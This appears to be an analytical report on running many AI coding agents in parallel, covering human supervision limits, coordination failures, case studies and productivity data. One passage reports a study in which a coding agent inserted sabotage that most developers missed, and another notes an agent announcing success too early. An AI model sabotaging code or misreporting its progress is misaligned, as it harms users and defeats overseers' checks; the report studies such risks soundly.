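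The two findings are compatible because the work that agents take over tends to be the easier part. The activities that most respondents found very demanding were understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written (59%), tracking changes across files, sessions or agents (58%), and dealing with doubt about whether the output was correct and complete (57%). Wu and colleagues relate this to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation can leave people with the hardest part of a job, watching over a system they no longer operate. Bainbridge also noted that the less often a system fails, the less practice people get at catching its failures. If so, a higher success rate could make each remaining failure harder to spot.

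Half of the respondents sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This was somewhat more common among those who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other work (correlation 0.24) or to deal with approval requests and other interruptions (0.22). Both correlations are weak, and they don't show which causes which. Overloaded developers may approve code without understanding it, or developers who don't understand the code may find supervision harder.

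People also skim agents' requests for permission to take actions such as running a command or opening a file of passwords. In the survey, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, the share was nearly as high, at 61%. Respondents who gave their agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at the requests they still received. Careful code review may not make up for this, because such actions can leave no trace in the code.

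These answers are self-reports from volunteers, and nobody measured how tired the respondents were or how many faults they missed. The researchers discarded about two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people answered too quickly. The results don't show whether the strain grows with the number of agents, though the difficulty of tracking changes across sessions suggests it might.

There is stronger evidence that people overlook serious faults when they barely check. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitoring system warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code. The most common failing was that developers barely reviewed the code.

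Careless checks can cancel the benefit of running more agents. In the model, each missed fault loses the user 1,200 minutes. If checks miss 20% of faults, a task with a 95% success rate takes an average of 47 minutes, including time lost later, and the user completes 1.3 tasks an hour. If fatigue raises the share of missed faults to 40%, output falls to 1.0 task an hour. The user wouldn't notice the drop right away, because the losses come later.

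### How one engineer can run 50 agents

Kathy Kam leads engineering for Kiro, an agent product from Amazon's cloud company AWS. In December 2026, Kam said that one engineer on the team might have as many as 50 agents running at once (Doerrfeld, 2026, *One engineer, 50 agents*). That is at least ten times as many sessions as OpenAI's engineers could comfortably manage. But this is a manager's description of how high the number can go, and it doesn't include an average, a typical run length or a count of accepted results.

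Much of the difference probably comes from what people count as an agent, as with Boris Cherny's subagents. Kam's team has agents that plan, write code, review it, fix it and open pull requests. If five agents work on each task, 50 agents cover only ten tasks. The developers in the interviews counted sessions, and they had to supervise each one themselves.

At 36 minutes of attention per task, one engineer can supervise ten tasks at once if the agents work alone for about five and a half hours at a time. Fifty separate tasks would need runs of more than 29 hours. If those fifty runs took only 90 minutes each, the engineer would have less than two minutes to brief, check and repair each task. That may be enough for a routine update covered by reliable tests, or when an AI reviewer does most of the checking, but it isn't enough for a person to review a new feature.

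Kam's engineers also do much of their supervising before the agents start. They divide the work so that each agent needs as few interruptions as possible, and write down the conventions that all the agents should follow. This takes attention too, which a count of running agents leaves out. Kam's team examines decisions that are hard to reverse, such as how the product handles memory, much more closely than small extensions that are easy to undo. An engineer could therefore run many agents on easily reversible work and still have time to check the harder decisions.

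OpenAI says its engineers got past the limit of three to five sessions by letting a system called Symphony assign an agent to every open ticket in the team's task tracker, instead of starting sessions themselves. Symphony restarts agents that crash or stall, and holds back tasks that have to wait for others. The tracker records what each agent is doing, so the engineers no longer need to remember it. On some teams, merged pull requests rose by 500% in the first three weeks.

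If those engineers were already fully busy and worked the same hours, each merged pull request must have taken about a sixth as much of their attention as before. Some of that saving is probably real, because they no longer had to watch sessions and restart stalled ones. But a single ticket can produce several pull requests, and Kotliarskyi and colleagues don't say how long people spent reviewing them or how the other teams fared. Three weeks is also too short for many hidden faults to appear.

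In return, the engineers gave up steering the agents while they worked, and some results were not at all what they wanted. The team responded by adding tests, documentation and reusable instructions to improve later attempts. Engineers still work directly with an agent on problems that are ambiguous or need strong judgment, usually one hard problem at a time while Symphony handles the routine tickets.

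## Parallel tasks that depend on each other

A person can have ten agents do ten separate tickets, build ten parts of one project, or all attempt the same task, as four runs of Codex did with the broken animation. The same success rate means something different in each case.

If every agent succeeds 90% of the time, ten separate tickets yield nine good results on average. If the tickets are parts of one feature that needs every part to work, the feature works 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), assuming that failures are independent and nobody repairs them. If ten agents attempt the same task, at least one is almost certain to succeed, but someone still has to identify a successful result.

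For the whole feature to work 90% of the time, each part would need a success rate of about 99%. Repairing faulty parts is usually easier than reaching that rate on the first attempt. If tests find four out of five faulty parts and the agents fix them, 98% of the parts end up working, and the feature works 82% of the time.

Failures are rarely independent, though. An error in the agents' shared instructions or a broken test machine can spoil all ten results at once. Suppose such a failure has a 5% chance of happening, and each agent otherwise succeeds 94.7% of the time, so that its overall success rate is still 90%.

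| | Independent failures | 5% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Good results from ten separate tickets, on average | 9 | 9 |
| All ten parts of a feature work | 35% | 55% |
| At least one of ten attempts succeeds | Almost 100% | 95% |

The feature is more likely to work because more of the failures fall in the same few projects. Someone with ten separate tickets still gets the same number of good tickets on average, but about one batch in twenty fails completely. If the shared failure is added to the ordinary 10% failure rate, both figures fall, to an average of 8.55 good tickets and a 33% chance that the feature works. Splitting a project among agents can add a shared cause of failure, because they all rely on the same plan.

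### How parts of a project collide

One of the two projects in the ParallelPilot experiment was Sparkmatch, a nearly empty dating app. Long and colleagues built two kinds of dependency into it. The matching algorithm uses preferences collected by a feature in another ticket, so the order matters. The tickets for swiping and for displaying matches change the same file, so they can be done in either order but not at the same time.

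Agents that work in the same folder can overwrite each other's edits to a shared file. If each agent has its own copy of the folder, the version control tool Git detects overlapping edits when the second agent's changes are merged, and somebody has to reconcile them.

Two changes can also pass their tests separately but fail together, which is harder to spot. For example, one agent might rename a function and update every call to it while another agent adds a new call under the old name. Both versions pass their tests, and Git merges them without a warning because they change different lines. The program then crashes when it reaches the new call.

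An early wrong assumption can spread through a whole group of agents. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the first agent's instructions and tracked the share of agents that adopted it. When agents worked in a chain, the error passed from one to the next. When an agent heard from several others, repeated mentions made it more likely to accept the error. For example, if each mention has a 30% chance of convincing an agent, three mentions have a 66% chance. A person who sees four agents agree may then think they confirmed the answer independently, when they all repeated the same mistake.

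Letting agents talk to each other doesn't reliably prevent these problems. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents' success fell by 30% on average when they worked together instead of alone. Their messages were often vague, badly timed or wrong. The agents also broke commitments and misjudged what the others planned to do.

### Separate copies, a plan, a coordinator and joint tests

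Teams usually combine four remedies, each of which deals with problems that the one before leaves open.

1. Each agent gets its own working copy of the code. This stops agents from overwriting each other while they work, but it only postpones conflicts until the changes merge. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of lecture slides, lists the belief that separate copies eliminate coordination conflicts as a common misunderstanding.

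2. Someone, or an agent, draws up a dependency plan. For every task, it lists which other tasks have to finish first and which files the agent will probably change. Only tasks that are ready and don't overlap start together. In Sparkmatch, work on the survey and the profile page can begin at once, while the matching algorithm waits for the survey. ParallelPilot lets a task start as soon as the developer has confirmed its own prerequisites, even if unrelated tasks are still running.

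3. An orchestrating agent hands out the tasks, keeps track of them and passes on what the other agents need to know. In CooperBench's *team harness ablation report*, a lead agent and one other agent passed 31 of 50 tasks together. Without a shared task list they passed 20, and without shared notes 15, both fewer than one agent passed alone.

4. Integration tests run on the combined code. They catch faults such as the call to the renamed function, which no test of a single change can find. The orchestrating agent then sends each failure to the agent responsible for that part.

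Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, combine a central manager, a dependency plan and separate workspaces in one system. They took all three from how human developers work together.

Planning may matter more for output than watching the agents does. In the ParallelPilot experiment, developers whose ratings for planning and coordination improved most with the tool tended to have the largest gains in tickets per minute (correlation 0.62). Better monitoring made people feel more efficient but had no significant link to how much they finished. With 16 participants and many possible comparisons, these results are only suggestive.

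### Where ParallelPilot's 14% comes from

For *When Parallelism Pays Off*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026) built Co-Coder, a system that writes whole software projects from a description. In their study, which Long and colleagues cite, better handling of dependencies improved the pass rate by 14% and brought a 2.1-fold speedup.

Co-Coder first has a language model outline the project: which files it needs, what each one defines and which other files it uses. It then divides the files among agents so as to keep this total low:

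T = W + αC

W is the time taken by the longest chain of work that must be done in order. C is the amount of information that has to pass between agents, and α converts it into time. Suppose a project has four files, A to D, that take ten minutes each, and B needs A and D needs C. One agent takes 40 minutes. Two agents, one with A and B and the other with C and D, take 20. With four agents, the work still takes 20 minutes because B has to wait for A and D has to wait for C, and there are also two handovers. If each handover counts as three minutes, T is 26 minutes, six more than with two agents.

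Real projects also have a few files that nearly everything else uses. Co-Coder gives each of these files its own agent, so that the file doesn't hold up a whole group. Work on a file starts as soon as the files it needs are ready. At the end, a lead agent runs the tests and sends each failure to the agent responsible for the faulty file.

The 2.1-fold speedup comes from the harder of two benchmarks, which consists of 18 Python projects averaging 12 files each. The table gives averages per project.

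| Method | Unit tests passed | Time | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20.1% | 46 min | $1.03 |
| One agent per file, no dependency plan | 23.3% | 30 min | $1.65 |
| Claude Code's agent teams | 16.3% | 11 min | $0.38 |
| Co-Coder | 34.1% | 22 min | $0.67 |

The 14% is a rise of 14 percentage points, from 20.1% to 34.1%, or 70% in relative terms. On the easier benchmark, the pass rate rose from 56.8% to 68.1% and the work went 1.8 times as fast. The gains were largest in projects whose files depended on each other most, as one would expect if the plan was responsible. Some of the improvement may still come from the rounds of repair at the end.

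All four methods used GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, including the one that ran in Claude Code, so the table is weak evidence of how today's agent teams perform. The pass rate is the share of tests that passed, not the share of projects that worked. On average, Co-Coder passed at most about two-thirds of the tests on any of the 18 projects, and none on two of them, so nobody could have merged the results as they stood.

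### Google's study of agent teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work without contact and the system joins their outputs. In a centralised team, an orchestrating agent hands out work and checks it. In a decentralised team, the agents debate, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and debate. The researchers, most of them at Google, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, 260 combinations in all. They used the same prompts and tools for every combination and gave each team the same total token budget as the single agent.

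The effect of using a team of agents depended mostly on whether the task could be split. On financial analysis, a centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and an orchestrator combined their findings.

On PlanCraft, a benchmark of Minecraft crafting tasks, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, though only the crafting was needed. On SWE-bench Verified, the teams did 2% to 15% worse than the single agent.

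The study is best known for a different result, on how agents amplify errors. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a blog post about an earlier version of the study with 180 combinations, reported that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The post described this as the rate at which one agent's mistake carries through to the final result. A reader could easily conclude that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

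The single agent already failed 53.4% of the time, so a team could not fail even twice as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives another limit, which is that a team of n agents can fail at most n times as often as one agent if errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result. The teams in Google's main experiments had at most four agents, so under those assumptions they could fail at most four times as often as one agent.

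According to the later version of the study, 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra computing work caused by coordination failures. These estimates are hard to interpret because the paper also records no coordination failures among independent agents, which never coordinate. The ratio of tasks failed by teams to tasks failed by a single agent is much smaller, at about 1.1 to 1.3 according to Kim and colleagues. Their average success rates give a ratio of 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for centralised teams.

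| | Tasks that succeeded | Failures compared with one agent | "Error amplification" in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Centralised team | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

A coordinator therefore helped, but on average it only brought the team back to a single agent's level. Teams helped less as the single agent got better, and this finding held up best in the researchers' statistical checks. When a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tended to lower the score.

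These results don't apply to someone who gives ten agents ten separate tickets, because the study split single tasks. The fixed budget also puts teams at a disadvantage, since each agent gets only a share of the tokens, while people who add agents in practice usually use more tokens in total. The study used only 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so the small differences on that benchmark could be due to chance.

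### A browser and a product built by agents

Cursor wanted to know whether ten times as much computing could produce ten times as much useful work, and chose a web browser as the test project. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes several designs that failed. A single agent lost track of the work and announced success too early. Lin then tried a group of equal agents that recorded their work in a shared file, with a lock that let only one agent update it at a time. Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and 20 of them did only as much work as one to three would have. They also chose small, safe changes because none was responsible for the whole project.

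In the design that worked, a planning agent is responsible for the goal and writes no code. It splits the work into tasks and can hand a large area to another planner. Each worker has its own copy of the codebase, completes one task and returns a note with its results and concerns.

Cursor dropped two safeguards. It removed an agent that checked and merged everything because hundreds of workers had to queue for it. It also dropped the rule that every commit must be free of errors, because a single typo could stop the whole system as many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Without the rule, Lin reports, errors stayed at a low and steady level because other agents soon fixed them. The 35% calculation assumes no repairs, but these agents kept making them, so a project with hundreds of interdependent parts can still work this way. Lin suggests a separate clean-up pass before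 any release.

The system ran for a week without human help and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Before that, people had redesigned it several times and repeatedly rewritten its instructions. Lin blames the original specification for the first browser's architecture, which couldn't be extended into a full browser. Agents also spent their time on obscure features, and they neglected speed until people set explicit time limits. Lin calls the code almost entirely runnable, but Cursor never intended outsiders to use the browser.

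*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which Codex wrote every line of an internal product with hundreds of users at the company. In five months, a team that grew from three engineers to seven merged about 1,500 pull requests, and the codebase reached about a million lines. Lopopolo estimates that this took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, though there was no second team to compare with.

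The engineers decided what to build, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and checked the outcome. They could review pull requests but didn't have to, and agents did most of the reviewing. When human testing became the bottleneck, the team gave every change its own running copy of the product, with logs, so that Codex could reproduce bugs and check its own fixes.

The team also restricted how parts of the code could depend on each other. Each area of the product has a fixed series of layers, and dependencies between layers can run in only one direction. Linters block any change that breaks this rule, and their error messages include instructions for fixing it. Lopopolo says companies usually put off such strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers. With agents, the team needed it from the start, because limiting the connections between parts of the code leaves fewer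 ways for one agent's change to break another's.

Even so, Codex copied poor patterns that were already in the code, and the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up. They later wrote their preferences down as rules and had agents look for violations and propose small fixes, most of which a person could review in under a minute. Lopopolo doesn't know whether the design of a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.

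### When the shared codebase becomes the limit

Even unrelated tickets depend on each other in one respect, because their results go into the same codebase through the same tools. At Cursor, hundreds of agents compiling the browser at once overloaded the machine's disk. Splitting the code into many self-contained packages cut waiting time and increased output several-fold.

Anthropic met this limit on a much larger scale. It reports in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Merged changes rose from an average of about 2,500 a day in May to over 30,000 a day in September, and source control became the company's biggest development bottleneck, according to *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026).

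The September figure seems to be a peak. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes an Anthropic chart that shows about 17,000 merges a day early in the month and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. Growth from the May average to early September was therefore closer to sevenfold than twelvefold, which is still very fast for a little over three months.

Every automated test run needs a fresh copy of the code, and Anthropic makes about 25 million of these copies a day. Each is over 25 gigabytes when compressed, so without shortcuts Git would have had to move more than 600 petabytes a day. A team of seven replaced Git with a system called Scion in five months, and Claude's coding ability helped them do it that fast.

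Scion does most of the work on central servers and keeps frequently used data in several layers of cache, so each machine has to store much less. According to InfoQ's *How Anthropic Redesigned Source Control for AI-Driven Development* (2026), this means people can no longer work offline. Willison quotes one of Scion's engineers as saying this hardly mattered because Claude is by far the heaviest user and is always online.

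Faster version control doesn't stop changes from breaking each other, and that risk grows faster than the number of merges. If tests take ten minutes and merges are spread evenly over the day, about 17 other changes land during each test at 2,500 merges a day, and about 208 at 30,000. If each of those changes had a one in 10,000 chance of clashing with the one being tested, the codebase would have about four clashes a day at the lower rate and 625 at the higher one. A 12-fold increase in merges therefore causes a 144-fold increase in clashes, unless the tests get faster or the code has fewer connections between its parts.

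## Whether more accepted work means more useful output

In early September 2026 Anthropic merged about seven times as many changes a day as in May, but its customers didn't necessarily get seven times as much from them. The last premise of the argument for running many agents is that a person's useful output rises in proportion to the number of tasks they complete. Testing this premise requires tracking what happens to the work after the merge.

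### From activity to value

Output can be measured at several points between writing code and a customer using it, and an increase in output at one point doesn't guarantee an increase at the next.

| What rises | What may not rise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lines written | Changes merged | An agent writes code that the developer throws away |
| Changes merged | Changes that last | The team later undoes or rewrites many of them |
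| Changes that last | Releases | The changes improve internal tools that the company never ships |
| Releases | Use by customers | Hardly anyone installs the new app |

Even use isn't quite the same as value, since a confusing menu may keep people in a product longer. Value can also rise while measured output falls, as when an engineer deletes code nobody needs.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

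He and colleagues studied 802 developers at the company that had ordered a doubling of output, using records from January 2024 to April 2026. The company met its target for merged pull requests per engineer in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

To estimate how much of the rise came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using Cursor or Claude Code, then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while those colleagues' output rose 10%, the estimated increase from AI would be about 18%.

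The estimated gain was 46% at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came from a rise that AI users and non-users shared. Better models or AI reviewers may have caused some of that shared rise, so He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 and 2.09.

The effect could be smaller, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods, which compare each developer only with those who had not yet started, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, but neither gain was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

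The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The added pull requests included plenty of new features and bug fixes, but the researchers had no measure of what the work was worth.

### What reverts fail to capture

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of pull requests as output rose. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the number of reverts still grew. At April 2026 levels of AI use, He and colleagues estimate that each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

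Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and these repairs don't count as reverts. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, more than new features, which rose 2.1-fold. The researchers didn't have the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

In the week after merging an AI-written pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same codebase than after merging other pull requests. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they were probably busier overall. Counting reverts also misses faults that nobody has noticed and features that work but have no users.

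Incidents are a more direct measure of harm. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring live systems, set out in August 2025 to double its productivity. According to Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, merges on its busiest weekday rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. Incidents rose from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 53 in the second quarter of 2026.

Honeycomb had 2.9 times as many incidents with about 2.5 times as many merges, so the rate of incidents per change rose only slightly. But responders had almost three times as many incidents to handle, and the company reports real strain on their teams. None of the incidents was a spectacular failure caused by AI, which Honeycomb credits to safeguards such as limited access and features it can switch off.

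Some of the added merges also replaced work that engineers used to do by hand. Commits with no sign of AI fell from about 120 a week to between 60 and 80, while AI-assisted ones grew from almost none to between 150 and 200. Honeycomb says it can't separate new capacity from replacement without a controlled experiment.

### From code to releases and downloads

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed work through to releases. They combined public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on who used its coding tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year could include people using AI privately.

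The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column includes only what the agents added, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output.

| | Autocomplete | Agents that a developer supervises live | Agents that work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
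| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

Adding up each row gives the study's main results. Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by about 180%, while releases rose by 30%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because only the 180% includes agents that work alone. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

Developers may adopt a tool just when they are about to be busy, which would exaggerate its measured effect. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% more for supervised agents.

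The estimates for releases are the least certain. They cover only the minority of developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before adoption. Releases rose 29% among Claude Code users but did not clearly rise among users of GitHub's supervised agent or Codex. A release can also contain any amount of work, so a team that ships monthly makes 12 releases a year however many features it puts into each one.

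Demirer and colleagues explain the falling percentages with a model of six stages, from lines of code to releases. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by:

G = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The numbers in the formula come from fitting the model to the results for autocomplete. The exponents reflect an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. Autocomplete users changed 3.28 times as many lines. Applied stage by stage to that increase, the formula predicts 54% more files changed and 9% more releases, close to the measured 51% and 10%.

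In this model, even unlimited code written without human effort would raise releases by only about 9%, because the later stages would still need as much human effort as before. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, which suggests that they also save effort at later stages. But the model is simple and holds human effort fixed, whereas in practice people who spend less time writing code can spend more on testing and releasing it.

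Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months did not increase, and neither did downloads of new Android apps or Chrome extensions.

The share of new iPhone apps that had fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps are mostly not reaching users. But the share with at least ten ratings fell only from about 21% to 14%, so if the number of new apps grew by more than half, more apps reached ten ratings than before. The store data have no comparison group, and they leave out improvements to existing apps and software that companies build for their own use.

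### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies measure different things, and their results are compatible. He and colleagues counted pull requests and reverts at one company but had no data on releases, while Demirer and colleagues measured releases across public projects but not reverts. A company could double its pull requests, keep its revert rate steady and make only 30% more releases.

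Both studies found gains of a similar size in pull requests. One would expect smaller gains at the company, because its developers already opened about five pull requests a week, while the average developer in the public data opened fewer than one. Demirer and colleagues found that supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

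The researchers disagree about why the gains grow over time. Demirer and colleagues credit better models, because the gain among early Claude Code users rose sharply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. In the study by He and colleagues, output rose with each developer's accumulated use of AI, and AI users did not gain more than non-users after any of three model releases. The comparison with non-users was weak, though, because only 36 developers had a month without recorded AI use after the last release.

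Honeycomb's records fit the explanation based on models. The number of people there using Claude Code barely changed between January and March 2026, but sessions per user more than tripled. The jump came a week after Claude Opus 4.6 launched.

### Eight times the code, four times the output

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

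In March 2026 Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its Claude Mythos Preview model, compared with having no AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. The company finds large gains plausible but expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

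Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, the figure would mean AI is as useful as having all technical employees do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Its author thinks this is very unlikely. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

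People also report smaller gains from AI when asked about value instead of speed. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Anthropic's estimate for its research as a whole was lower still. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed. It had become less confident in that judgment because its tests no longer measured further improvement in the models.

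These figures can all be roughly right. Suppose a research project spends 60% of its time on work that agents make eight times as fast, and the other 40% waiting for experiments to run. The project then takes 47.5% as long as before, so it is only about 2.1 times as fast.

The speed of research also depends on computing power and on whether researchers choose the right experiments, not just on how many tasks staff complete. An engineer can finish four times as many tasks and still wait just as long for a training run, and one good idea can speed up progress without anyone completing more tasks. Anthropic's judgment about its research as a whole therefore neither confirms nor refutes the staff's fourfold estimate.

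### Time saved and the number of agents

A METR note from February 2026 is one of the few sources that relate the number of agents a person runs to the time they save. It covers 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript. Dividing this estimate by the time the person spent gave a time-savings factor of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

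The person with the largest savings ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Days with more agents running also tended to have larger savings. These patterns are consistent with parallel work raising output, but they can't show that it does, because someone with many easy, separate tasks can run more agents and will also save more time on each task.

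METR's researcher treats these savings as a soft upper limit on the true gain in productivity. The model usually estimated longer times than people did for the same work, and staff don't use Claude Code all day. Someone who is four times as fast during four hours of coding but spends another four hours in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done overall.

The method may also miss much of the time people spend checking. It counts a ten-minute period as working time only if the person typed a message to the agent during that period. Half an hour spent reading an agent's code without typing a message would not count, although that time is the most likely to limit how many agents a person can run.

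### Why useful output may lag behind

Review delays could explain part of the drop from pull requests to releases in Demirer and colleagues' results. At the company He and colleagues studied, total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, and AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. But review delays can't explain the largest drop Demirer and colleagues found, from lines of code to pull requests opened, because it happens before a colleague reviews anything.

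Another explanation is that agents make low-value tasks quick enough to be worth doing. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand but is worth only 45 minutes of a person's time, so nobody would do it without AI. If an agent cuts the human time to 30 minutes, the gain is 15 minutes, but a study of time saved would record 90.

AI agents clearly do some work that people would not otherwise have done. METR asked one staff member about eight pull requests and found that work the person would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time to do everything by hand. At Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but the company had never thought them worth four years of an engineer's time.

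The app store results could mean that people have only so much time for new apps, or that the new apps are worse. Demirer and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. Limited demand is less likely to hold back a company with a long list of features that customers have already asked for.

Companies may also be slow to change how they work. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer attributes the gap to workflows designed before AI and suggests moving people to later stages, such as releasing and maintaining products. Old code may be an obstacle too. He and his colleagues found that AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

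Finally, the benefits may take time to appear. Releases in Demirer and colleagues' data rose gradually after adoption, and the app store data cover little more than a year of widespread agent use. If lag is the main cause of the gap, it should close on its own.

Low-value work has the most direct evidence behind it, and it probably explains much of the difference between time saved and value gained. The existing data can't show how much each of the other causes contributes, but each would leave different signs:

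| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Review delays | Finished changes pile up, and adding reviewers leads to more releases |
| Low-value tasks | The gap shrinks when researchers count only work that people would have done anyway |
| Limited demand | Equally good new products get fewer users each as their number grows |
| Slow organisational change | Companies that reorganise gain more than others with the same tools |
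| Lag | Early adopters' releases and customer use keep rising after their coding activity levels off |

A controlled experiment could test several of these at once. Teams would rank their planned work by value before anyone knew which tasks would go to agents. Researchers would then randomly allow some teams to run many agents, limit the others to one, and follow the results for a year or more. If the teams with many agents finished more tasks but no more of the highly ranked ones, the extra work would be mostly low-value. If they finished more of the highly ranked tasks but customers used the product no more than before, the cause would be release schedules, demand or lag.
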